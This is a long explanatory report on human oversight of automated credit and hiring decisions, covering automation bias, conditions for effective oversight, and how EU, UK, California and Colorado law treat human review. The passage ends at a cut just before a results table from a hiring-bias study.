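# Human oversight of AI in decisions about credit, jobs and other significant matters

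## What effective oversight requires and how it erodes

Human oversight of AI is the supervision of an AI system by people who can step in when it goes wrong. Lenders, employers, insurers and public bodies rely on it when they use software to score, rank or reject people, and many say that a person makes the final decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight by its purpose. It is a deliberate activity that an organisation has to assign and train people for, and it is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, reviewing every case is not effective oversight if the reviewer never catches a mistake.

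### A loan application, from data to refusal

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a woman applies online for a loan of £8,000. The bank's system uses her application form, her account history and a credit agency's record of her debts to calculate a score for how likely she is to repay. She scores 570, below the bank's threshold of 600, so a lending officer's screen shows a red marker and the word "decline" above a short summary that mentions a recent default. The officer reads the summary and clicks "confirm", and the applicant receives a refusal letter that evening. The recorded default was a disputed phone bill that the phone company had cancelled months earlier.

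Most of the subject's terms apply to this case. The refusal is a *significant decision*, meaning one that has a legal or similarly serious effect on a person. The bank is the *deployer*, as distinct from the developer that built the system. The score, the red marker and the summary are all *recommendations* because each points towards a decision. The officer is a *reviewer* because she checks recommendations in individual cases. She and a colleague who compares refusal rates across thousands of applicants, without seeing this file, are both *overseers*, the term for anyone responsible for oversight of individual cases or of patterns across many cases. If the officer had approved the loan despite the red marker, that would have been an *override*. The *override rate* is the share of reviewed cases in which reviewers go against the recommendation.

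*Meaningful human involvement* means that a person considers the case before the decision takes effect and has the competence, information and authority to change it. A significant decision made without it is *automated decision-making* (ADM), even if people took part in the process. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, uses much the same test in draft guidance. Under the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), a simple points rule can count as ADM, just as machine learning can.

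The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) gives the example of an employer whose system searches job applications for certain words, skills or qualifications, then scores or ranks them. High scorers may go on to an interview with the hiring manager, while anyone below the threshold may be rejected before a recruiter sees their application. Such an employer can truthfully say that a person chooses every new hire, even though no person considered most of the applicants it rejected.

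### Why organisations automate

Organisations have good reasons to automate these decisions. A system can quickly process applications that would take staff weeks, so small firms can grow without hiring a department to handle forms. It also applies the same criteria to everyone, whereas two loan officers can reach different answers on the same file and may never record their reasons. The ICO points out that an organisation can audit and improve the criteria of an automated process. Automation can also save money. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions expects its systems for detecting fraud in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, to save £1.6 billion by 2030–31, according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment.

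Unaided human judgement is also biased, and applicants recognise this. In the public research behind the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, people accepted that ADM can make hiring fairer and more consistent, and were generally comfortable with software that filters CVs. They worried more about online behavioural assessments and about new biases replacing old ones. The concern about bias is justified, because a system trained on past decisions can repeat their prejudices, and one piece of out-of-date data can affect many people.

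*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) observes that developers build many AI systems in the hope of improving on human experts, yet those same imperfect experts must then supervise them. People sometimes override correct recommendations. A reviewer is useful when she catches errors like the one involving the cancelled phone bill. If she can't, the bank pays for a review that leaves the system's errors in place.

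### How the human step erodes

Suppose the lending officer spent 20 minutes on each application before the system arrived, and got through 21 in a seven-hour day. The system's score and summary cut the time to seven minutes per application. For a while she uses the spare time on difficult files. Then two colleagues leave, the bank does not replace them, and 60 files a day becomes the norm. A year later the norm is 140, which leaves her three minutes for each.

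Suppose a reviewer at a bank checks 140 loan recommendations from a system that is wrong in two cases out of a hundred. About three of the recommendations will be wrong, so if she confirms every one, she will be right about 137 times. Nothing distinguishes the wrong recommendations from the rest, and wrong refusals are especially hard to detect because applicants who never got the loan cannot show the bank that they would have repaid it.

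Under these conditions, people develop *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, or to miss problems it fails to flag. Sterz and colleagues stress that this is most likely with systems that work well, because it is then rational for people to focus on other things. When months pass without bad consequences, the habit becomes what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

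As disagreement becomes rarer, it also becomes harder. An officer can confirm a recommendation with one click, but overriding it takes a written justification and perhaps a manager's signature, and the officer's name is on the file if the borrower later defaults. Sterz and colleagues expect that some reviewers who must report each override will let a doubtful recommendation stand when they think they could not explain their objection well. They also note that having to justify decisions may make people pay closer attention. The effect probably depends largely on whether the bank asks for reasons only when an officer disagrees.

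Staff then fall out of practice. An officer who no longer builds assessments from bank statements gets worse at it, and recruits who joined after the system arrived never learned. In the survey for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 55% of industry respondents named loss of human oversight as a risk of AI. Among traditional institutions, 60% were worried about losing oversight and about "collective forgetting", compared with 42% of regulators. The survey measured worry rather than skill, but the group closest to the work was more worried.

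By this point the bank's manual still states that an officer reviews every application, and no one ever decided to stop reviewing them. Gaube and colleagues call the result an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it. The bank can't detect this from its own statistics, because an override rate of 0.3% could mean either that the system is excellent or that the officer has stopped reading. To tell which, the bank needs something like *seeded errors*, test cases with recommendations known to be wrong, which it places among the officer's ordinary files.

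Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which human operators caught the mistakes of automated systems, and they describe the overall evidence as mixed. Their account of what helps and hinders oversight is conceptual, and they say parts of it still need considerable empirical research.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They hold that an overseer is effective, meaning that she can reduce risk reliably, if and only if she has causal power (some available action would avert the risk), epistemic access (she knows that the risk is there and which action would help), self-control (she can carry out that action) and fitting intentions (she wants to).

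Causal power is the power to change the outcome. The lending officer has it if she can approve the loan and the approval stands. A "pseudo-option" doesn't give her this power, because it only seems to make a difference. Examples are a stop button that is broken and an action that others in the workplace disregard by default. The officer's override button is also a pseudo-option if a team leader routinely reverses approvals that go against the score. The power need not always be great. For a tool that assesses university applications, Sterz and colleagues think it might be enough that the overseer can disregard an output and report problems to the supplier.

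Epistemic access means having sufficient, though not complete, knowledge of the situation. The officer needs to know that the score relies on the credit agency's record, that such records contain mistakes, and where she could check this one, but she does not need to understand the mathematics of the score. The summary on her screen included none of the information she needed.

Self-control depends a good deal on working conditions as well as character. It requires being able to choose any available course of action and follow through. Someone badly short of sleep lacks it, and so does someone whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a worker who monitors a fleet of self-driving vehicles. Reviewing files for seven hours, at three minutes each, is not obviously less dull.

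An overseer has fitting intentions when they want to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due. The extreme failure is malice, as when a racist overrides a university's system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Conflicts between roles are probably more common. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must guard against unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict. Managers can influence intentions through the job itself. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 study that draws on workshops and work design theory, links intentions to motivating and satisfying work, but says it offers designers no way to keep out people with bad intentions.

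An overseer needs all four conditions. Someone who can override decisions without understanding them will do so at random, while someone who sees the errors but has no power to intervene can't correct them. Sterz and colleagues add that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. If they are right, a bank that denies its officer any of these three cannot fairly blame her for the refusal, although they warn against drawing conclusions about legal liability from their argument.

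The conditions are deliberately vague about how much knowledge is "sufficient" and which intentions are "fitting", since overseeing a factory robot and overseeing a loan desk require different things, and Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. But they don't specify how much is enough in a given setting, so the conditions are more useful for finding weaknesses in an oversight arrangement than for certifying that it is adequate.

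### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI. The list, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces, includes recruitment, credit scoring, eligibility for essential public benefits, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not car insurance. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement alone does not change a system's classification.

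Articles 14 and 26(2) of the Act matter most here. Article 14 covers the system as the developer (the "provider" in the Act) supplies it. The system must enable the people who oversee it to do five things, listed as (a) to (e) in paragraph 4 (European Commission, *Article 14*). Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). The table follows Sterz and colleagues' comparison of their conditions with the Act.

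| Condition | In the loan case | Nearest requirement in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The officer can approve the loan, and the approval stands | Ability to disregard, override or reverse an output (14(4)(d)) or stop the system (14(4)(e)); authority (26(2)) |
| Epistemic access | She can find out what the score rests on | Understanding the system's capacities and limits (14(4)(a)), awareness of automation bias (14(4)(b)), correct interpretation of output (14(4)(c)); competence and training (26(2)) |
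| Self-control | She has the attention and freedom to act on her own judgement | Partly awareness of automation bias (14(4)(b)), and the ability to override or stop (14(4)(d) and (e)) |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to get the case right | Little direct equivalent; fines give organisations a reason to comply |

The match is decent, but it has gaps that matter for credit and jobs. As Sterz and colleagues point out, Article 14(4) covers the system's output but not its input, and the woman's loan application failed because of an input. Article 26(4) requires deployers to use relevant and representative input data where they control it, but data can be representative of a whole population and still be wrong about one phone bill. Neither article mentions time or caseload, so an officer with three minutes per file would have to rely on the words "necessary support". Requiring "awareness" of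 automation bias is a modest demand, since a person can be aware of the bias and still give in to it. For remote biometric identification, the Act generally requires two competent people to verify each identification separately, but it has no such rule for loans or jobs.

As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to these systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Legislators cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. If a bank puts a scoring system into service before December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only if the system's design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private lender could therefore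 use an old model for years without having to comply with Articles 14 and 26, though data protection law applies throughout.

### How common such systems are

Few UK businesses report using automated decision-making (ADM). In a 2024 government survey used in the ICO's March 2026 impact assessment, 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported using it, as did 10% of those with 250 or more employees. Even so, 91% of UK adults have concerns about computers making important decisions without human input.

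The 1% figure depends on how firms describe themselves. A system counts as ADM only if no human is meaningfully involved, so a firm that believes its staff are reviewing decisions will call its system "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics" and say it does not use ADM. The bank in the loan example would say the same in good faith. The ICO infers that true ADM is uncommon because many systems keep a level of human involvement. That inference is weak, because "a level" may mean an officer who has three minutes to review a case and press a confirm button. The assessment also reports that 84% of organisations using AI check its outputs and that 67%, apparently of all these organisations rather than of the 84%, check them significantly. These figures are also self-reported, and they cover every kind of AI.

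Figures for finance are better but easy to misread. The same assessment reports that 75% of UK financial firms used AI in 2024 and that 55% of their AI applications "involved ADM" (automated decision-making). Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*, which covers the underlying survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, describes the 55% more loosely, as having "some degree" of automated decision-making. Only 2% of applications were fully autonomous. The two authorities are working on an update, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found in April 2026 that 81% of the financial firms it surveyed worldwide were adopting AI, and that 54% were at least piloting it for credit risk and underwriting. More than half of the firms in that survey were fintechs, so the difference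 between 75% and 81% is not evidence of a trend.

For hiring, the most telling evidence comes from the ICO's conversations with over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The employers volunteered and the ICO was not auditing them, so the results cannot give a national rate. Most of these employers thought their tools were decision support, mainly because they believed their processes included meaningful human involvement. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the evidence they supplied indicated that in practice they were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. A survey that only asked whether they used automated decision-making would have recorded most of them as not using it.

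## Establishing whether a person or the system makes the decision

Anyone setting up oversight first has to find out whether a person or the system makes the decisions now, because data protection rules in the EU, the UK and California impose duties on automated decision-making (ADM) that do not apply to decisions by people. Three questions are enough for most cases: what the decision is, whether it is significant, and whether a person's part in it is enough to make it a human decision.

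Identifying the employee who clicks the final button is not enough to establish that a person made the decision. Suppose a retailer advertises ten customer-service jobs and receives 600 applications. A tool bought from a vendor scores each applicant's answers to an online questionnaire and marks 100 people green, 170 amber and 330 red. The hiring manager's dashboard shows the colours, the answers and the CVs. She reads all the green applications and 40 of the amber ones, at about six minutes each, then scrolls through the rest and rejects them in batches. She interviews 25 people, with their scores in front of her, and hires ten. She made every click herself, but she rejected 460 of the 590 unsuccessful applicants without reading anything they had written.

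### What is the decision?

Each of the 600 applicants received a decision, most of them at the first sift, though the retailer would probably describe its decision as hiring ten people. An assessor therefore has to list every point at which someone can drop out or get worse terms, and examine each one separately. The manager's careful interviews don't show how she treated applicants she never interviewed. The ICO, the UK regulator, found the same unevenness among real employers, who gave some candidates full attention but rejected others in the same hiring round with a click after a low score.

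The organisation that sends a refusal may not even be the one that made the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU established this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency (C-634/21). The case concerned Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Such processing expressly includes profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone or predict what they will do. The Court reads this right as a prohibition in principle, so it applies without anyone having to invoke it. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

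A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA explained its method in outline but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision.

The Court disagreed, taking "decision" to be a broad term that can include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated profiling, and the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court concluded that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it to start, carry out or end a contract. It was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an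 explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

Under this reasoning, the calculation of the score was solely automated because no person took part in it, whatever happened later at the bank. A loan officer's involvement matters only if it means that the bank does not draw strongly on the score, so an officer who signs off nearly every refusal that the score points to makes no difference. The Court set no percentage, and "almost all" was a finding about the facts in one case. The ruling plainly covers a lender that refuses almost everyone below a certain score, but it is unclear whether it covers one that refuses 60% of them.

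The ruling's reasoning fits the retailer's vendor if the vendor calculates the colours and its customers reject nearly every red applicant, but the vendor may be in a different legal position from SCHUFA. SCHUFA ran its own database and sold scores from it, whereas many hiring vendors only process applicants' data on the employer's instructions. When one organisation both scores and decides, as the bank did with the £8,000 loan and the cancelled phone bill, a court would be more likely to treat the score and the officer's click as a single decision by the bank. Whether a person made that decision would then depend on what the officer did before clicking.

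Applying a simple rule can be a decision too. An employer that automatically rejects anyone without a driving licence may say that a person made the decision by writing the rule. The ICO rejects a similar argument about fit scores, the suitability ratings that many recruitment tools produce. Managers and psychologists often help configure these tools, but they do so long before anyone applies, so their work cannot change the outcome for a particular applicant.

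### Is it significant?

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or status, for example by ending a contract or refusing a benefit. The threshold for a "similarly significant" effect is less clear. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention as examples, so the retailer's rejections qualify. For other cases, guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 list factors to consider: how strongly the decision affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes the person from something.

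Platform work has produced harder cases because each decision is small, and an assessor who looked at one ride at a time would miss the combined effect. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in April 2023 on claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. A driver loses only a few pounds or euros when a ride goes to someone else, but the court treated Uber's automated matching of drivers to rides, and its automated fares, as affecting drivers significantly because their income depended on both. It took a similar view of Ola's use of fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles to allocate work.

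California and Colorado, the two American states with the most detailed rules, each list the areas of life their rules cover, but the lists differ (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). California regulates "significant decisions" and Colorado "consequential decisions". Both cover lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Colorado adds insurance and essential public services and benefits. California's rules apply only to decisions to provide or deny something, while Colorado's also apply to prices or other terms likely to materially limit a person's access. An insurer whose system prices a driver out of cover could therefore fall under Colorado's law but not California's.

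Colorado's rules expressly include loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), so they can apply to decisions about existing borrowers as well as applicants. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* excludes routine scheduling, customer-service triage, advertising and fraud prevention, among other things.

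Ranking applicants can determine who is rejected, which is easy to overlook because the system doesn't explicitly reject anyone. If a manager reads from the top of the list and stops after 140 names, the applicant in place 141 loses the job because of their rank.

### Does a person's part in it count?

Uber lost another of the Amsterdam cases on this question. It had deactivated drivers' accounts, which for a driver amounts to dismissal, after its systems flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber argued that specialist staff in Kraków had investigated before anyone lost an account, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal court disagreed, finding that the human intervention was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". It noted that Uber had failed to show what qualifications or knowledge the staff had. Uber had a real team and procedure, but it could not produce evidence that the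 team's work had made a difference to these drivers.

Under the 2018 guidelines, an employer likewise cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone routinely apply the system's output. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package of changes to data law. The new text would begin by stating that a solely automated significant decision is lawful if it meets one of the existing exceptions. It would also make clear that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would help online lenders most. The rewording is still a proposal. The Omnibus regulation that became law in July 2026 postponed duties under the AI Act and left Article 22 unchanged. Even if legislators adopt the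 rewording, the test would still be whether a decision is "solely" automated, so organisations would still have to establish whether a person's part in it counts.

Employers in the EU have a reason to establish soon whether a person or the system makes their hiring decisions, because the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, has chosen recruitment for its coordinated enforcement action in 2027. In these yearly exercises, participating authorities examine the same subject in their own countries and pool their findings.

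Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, in force since February 2026, a decision is based solely on automated processing if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The ICO considers that this only clarifies what its guidance already required. Someone with the authority to change a decision is still not meaningfully involved if she applies the system's result without considering whether it is right.

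Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. UK employers may generally use automated decision-making if they provide safeguards, such as telling people about the decision and letting them contest it, though tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. Most of the 30-odd employers that talked to the Information Commissioner's Office believed they were only using decision support, so many had not provided these safeguards.

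Employers reasoned that people made the decisions because hiring managers had to look at the fit scores, usually on a dashboard, and select by hand the candidates who would go forward. But the employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates ranked near the bottom.

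The ICO illustrates the problem with a case much like the retailer's. A manager can see each candidate's answers and overall score, shown as red, amber or green. She has been trained to review all the scores. In practice she concentrates on the greens, may look at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that she has rubber-stamped the red rejections, so these are solely automated decisions. Her training and access to the answers don't change that, because she did not use them.

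In a contrasting example, a tool ranks candidates on their answers to interview questions. A recruiter reviews all the scores, profiles and answers, can consult other material such as CVs, and weighs the tool's recommendations before deciding on each candidate. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement.

Many real processes fall somewhere between these examples. The ICO does not specify how long someone must look at an application for it to count as more than a glance, and its verdict covers candidates marked red but not those marked amber. An assessor can still collect relevant facts. For the retailer, these include which applications the manager opened, for how long, and how often she took forward a candidate the tool had marked red. If the dashboard keeps a log, the assessor can find most of this in an afternoon.

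The ICO says employers can either make sure that a person is meaningfully involved in the decision about every candidate, including the low scorers, or accept that the tool is making decisions and provide the safeguards. Human attention to the best candidates does not count as involvement in the decisions about the others. An employer might object that a tool is hardly worth buying if a person must still read every application. The ICO acknowledges that these tools exist to reduce human labour, but it still expects employers to take one of the two options.

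Full automation may also be more common than official figures suggest. The ICO cites a survey from Zinc in which 37% of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals reported automating rejections entirely. In the government's 2024 survey, 1% of businesses reported using automated decision-making. The two surveys covered very different populations, and Zinc sells background checks, so 37% is a poor estimate for employers as a whole. But it suggests that the 1% figure is a poor guide to how common automated decisions are in recruitment.

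The ICO published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) as an updated draft on 31 March 2026 and was still consulting on it in June. Once the guidance is final, the ICO intends to withdraw the previous version and use the new one in a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. Guidance specifically on recruitment is also due. Until the final texts appear, the wording of Article 22A is more reliable than any detail in the draft.

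### California: technology that replaces human decisions

California's privacy regulator has rules for "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT), which businesses must comply with from 1 January 2027. The rules cover systems that compute an output from people's personal data to "replace or substantially replace" a human's decision. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan, human involvement means that the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

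This is close to the UK test but in one respect easier to apply, because the requirement to analyse other relevant information gives an assessor something definite to look for. The retailer's manager meets that requirement for the applications she read, but not for the other 460, where she looked only at a colour on a dashboard, which is the system's output.

Mondaq's *CCPA finalizes rules on implicit bias risks*, an article on financial services, also concludes that a lender cannot avoid the rules with nominal human review if an algorithm drives the decision. It lists credit scoring, loan underwriting and automated customer onboarding among the affected systems. Whether a lender is affected will depend on what its underwriters do, because a decision falls outside the definition if an underwriter really analyses the file.

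Many small organisations fall outside the regulations, which apply only to businesses that the state's privacy law covers. The law covers businesses that have roughly $28 million or more in annual revenue, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information.

In 2026 California passed a separate law, SB 947, that bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. Disputes under it may resemble the Uber drivers' case, because an employer will nearly always be able to name somebody who approved the dismissal. The law protects people who already have a job, so the retailer's rejected applicants would have to rely on the privacy regulations instead.

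### Colorado: a score that the decision-maker saw

Colorado defines the same term, ADMT, much more broadly. Its Act, which replaced an earlier AI law in May 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies the term to any technology, including decision support, whose output people use to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The law has no size threshold, and Zweifel-Keegan notes that it also applies to non-profit organisations.

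A system is "covered" by the Act only if its output materially influences a consequential decision. The deployer of a covered system must give people notices, explanations and a chance of human review. To count as a material influence, the output must be more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor in making the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental and clerical uses do not count.

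An outsider can hardly ever prove that a score affected an outcome, and even the person who made the decision may not know. Colorado's Attorney General addressed this problem in rules adopted on 19 November 2026, which shift the burden of proof. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruitment newsletter, quotes the adopted text. Under Rule 6.2, an output about a person, such as a rank, score, classification or recommendation, is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision if the deployer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process".

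The deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output, and had the time reasonably necessary to do so. It can also point to her authority to carry out her own review, her expertise in the subject, and the fact that her decision was not consistent with the output. In the retailer's case, evidence of an inconsistent decision would help if the manager read the CV of an applicant marked green by the tool and then rejected her. It could not help with applicants marked red, because any whom the manager took forward would have had nothing to complain of at that stage.

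Rule 6.3 gives a hiring example. A manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each one's AI score. The presumption still applies because she saw the score while deciding, but she can probably rebut it as long as she "can provide evidence of the review". If she hires the top name on the list and looks at nothing else, she has no rebuttal. Staney also quotes the law firm Fisher Phillips, which warns employers that having a human make the final decision does not by itself rebut the presumption.

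Under Article 22 of the GDPR and under California's rules, a decision falls outside the regime if a human reviewer properly considers the case. Colorado also requires the deployer to be able to prove that the reviewer did so, which leaves a conscientious manager who keeps no record in much the same position as a careless one. Colorado's Act defines "meaningful human review" as review by a trained person who considers the primary evidence and does not default to the system's output. People can request this review after a refusal, but it does not exempt the original decision.

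Staney reports that the rules are adopted but not yet final. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that a court order also bars enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules in a challenge by the AI company xAI, which sued over the earlier law in April 2026. Even after that, only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, and deployers will have 60 days to correct a violation. The presumption settles only whether a system is covered, not whether anyone discriminated.

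### Objections to Colorado's approach

Business groups objected to the law's breadth before the Attorney General had drafted any rules. The technology industry association CCIA (2026) argued in July that "non-de minimis factor" is a much lower threshold than California's "replace or substantially replace". It wanted a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the Act wherever a human keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person refers to the output. Such a presumption would have exempted most of the employers that talked to the ICO, since their managers formally had full authority.

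*Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), by AFSA, a trade association for consumer lenders, describes the Act as far broader than California's rules or the GDPR, and objects that it could capture routine lending processes that federal law already regulates. The comparison with the GDPR is fair for a lender whose staff really assess each file. It is less convincing where a score nearly always decides the outcome, because the SCHUFA ruling brings that score within Article 22 of the GDPR as well.

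In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to the presumption in the draft of 6 October. The presumption applied if the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw argued that this confuses correlation with causation, because the presumption applies even when a trained reviewer reaches the same conclusion as the tool on independent grounds. It would therefore apply more often as the tool and the reviewer got better. He added that it removes the incentive to have people review decisions at all.

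He is right that agreement is weak evidence of influence. If the tool is correct 98 times in 100, a reviewer who ignores it and does her job well will still agree with it almost every time. The adopted rule, as Staney quotes it, no longer depends on agreement, but it does not do what Crenshaw wanted either. It now applies to any such output that the deployer saw in time, whatever the decision was, and disagreement has become evidence for the deployer.

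That answers the complaint about causation only in part, because seeing a score does not prove that it had an effect either. A better defence of the rule is that it makes sense for the deployer to produce the evidence, since it knows how long the manager spent and what she opened, and the rejected applicant does not. The point about incentives seems weaker under the adopted text. An employer can avoid the regime if it gives managers time and other material to read and records what they do with it, but not if it provides only a token review. The rule does add paperwork for employers whose reviewers were already doing the job properly.

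Crenshaw also asked the state to confirm that fixed cut-offs set by people, such as eligibility thresholds, are not covered at all, arguing that such tools involve no discretion. That is true, but it is a poor reason to exempt them, because an applicant just below the threshold is turned down under a rule that nobody reconsidered in her case.

Timing was a common complaint. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months between the final rules being published and the duties taking effect. It did not accept the Attorney General's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" as a substitute, because such a promise does not bind him later. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar demands from technology, banking and other business groups at the public hearing on 26 October, along with concern about conflicts with existing laws.

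Consumer groups thought the drafts too weak. In joint comments, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the proposals a positive step, but EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm. The Act gives some grounds for concern because it excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review of administrative processing. It also excludes summaries more generally if the system produces no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. Yet a summary can influence a reader as much as a score. In the loan case, the officer's summary mentioned a recent default but not that the phone company had cancelled the bill. If the bank had dropped the score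 and the red marker but kept the summary, it could have argued that the Act did not apply, and it would probably still have refused the applicant.

### One hiring process under four laws

The table applies each law to the retailer's applicants, assuming the retailer recruits in all four places and is large enough for California's rules to apply. It treats the sift, the reading and the interviews as separate decisions. Each is significant because it ends some applicants' chance of a job.

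| Rejected applicants | EU: GDPR Article 22 | UK: Article 22A | California: ADMT regulations | Colorado: rules adopted in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 460 marked red or amber, whom the manager rejected unread | Automated. Unlawful unless an exception applies | Automated. Generally lawful with safeguards | ADMT. The manager analysed nothing besides the colour | Covered. She saw the colour and has no review to prove |
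| 115 whose answers and CVs she read before rejecting them | Probably not automated, if she could depart from the colour and sometimes did | Not automated, if she weighed each case | Not ADMT, if she also knew how to interpret the score | Covered, unless the retailer can show what she read and that she had enough time |
| 15 whom she interviewed with the score in view | Not automated, unless the score settled the result | Not automated | Not ADMT, on the same condition | Covered, unless the retailer has evidence of the review, as in the example in Rule 6.3 |

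The four laws give the same result for the 460 people the manager did not consider, even though she clicked "reject" for each of them. The laws differ on the 130 people she did consider, mainly over proof.

The retailer could have the manager read the 460 applications too and decide them herself, which would take another 46 hours at six minutes each. Otherwise it has to treat those rejections as automated and give the applicants what each law requires. In the EU, it would first need an exception that applies. Consent is doubtful, because people who need a job are rarely free to refuse. Necessity is also doubtful when the retailer could have made time for the manager to read the applications.

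## What reviewers do when the recommendation is wrong

If the retailer's manager read all 600 applications, most of the laws above would treat her as the person deciding, but the result might still be exactly what the tool proposed. Researchers have studied how much reviewers change by giving people biased or mistaken recommendations and by examining decision records from workplaces that use such systems.

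Automation bias can lead a reviewer to act on a wrong recommendation, as the loan officer did in refusing a loan over the cancelled phone bill. This is a *commission error*. It can also lead to an *omission error*, in which the reviewer misses something the system did not flag, such as a forged payslip in a loan application with a green marker, and approves the loan. People can also err in the opposite direction through *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to disregard a system's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when the system is still more accurate than they are.

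*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) points out that researchers have mostly studied automation bias and algorithm aversion in different kinds of work. Evidence of automation bias comes largely from aircraft cockpits, medical diagnosis and control rooms, where a careful person could find the right answer. Evidence of algorithm aversion comes mostly from forecasting, where everyone is bound to be wrong sometimes. Lending and hiring decisions are forecasts based on facts that can be checked, so a reviewer could plausibly show either tendency.

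### Equal candidates and a racially biased system

Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), asked American adults from an online panel to choose people for job interviews, and analysed the choices of 528 participants. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and pick three candidates. Two candidates were qualified White men and two were equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was suited to a different job, and picking him showed that the participant was not paying attention.

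Names and memberships of student and heritage societies signalled each candidate's race. Forty other people had rated the work histories, and the researchers used the ones with the most similar ratings, so a preference for one race could not reflect merit. Participants had to pick three of four qualified people, so each of them had to favour one race by two to one.

All participants did the first round without AI. In the next three rounds, they saw recommendations from a simulated system that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. For moderate bias, the researchers either copied the rates at which three real language models had preferred White candidates or reversed those rates. The severely biased system recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. Half of the 16 occupations were high-status jobs such as computer systems analyst, and half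 were low-status jobs such as housekeeper.

The table gives the share of cases in which the system favoured White candidates, and the estimated share in which participants did.

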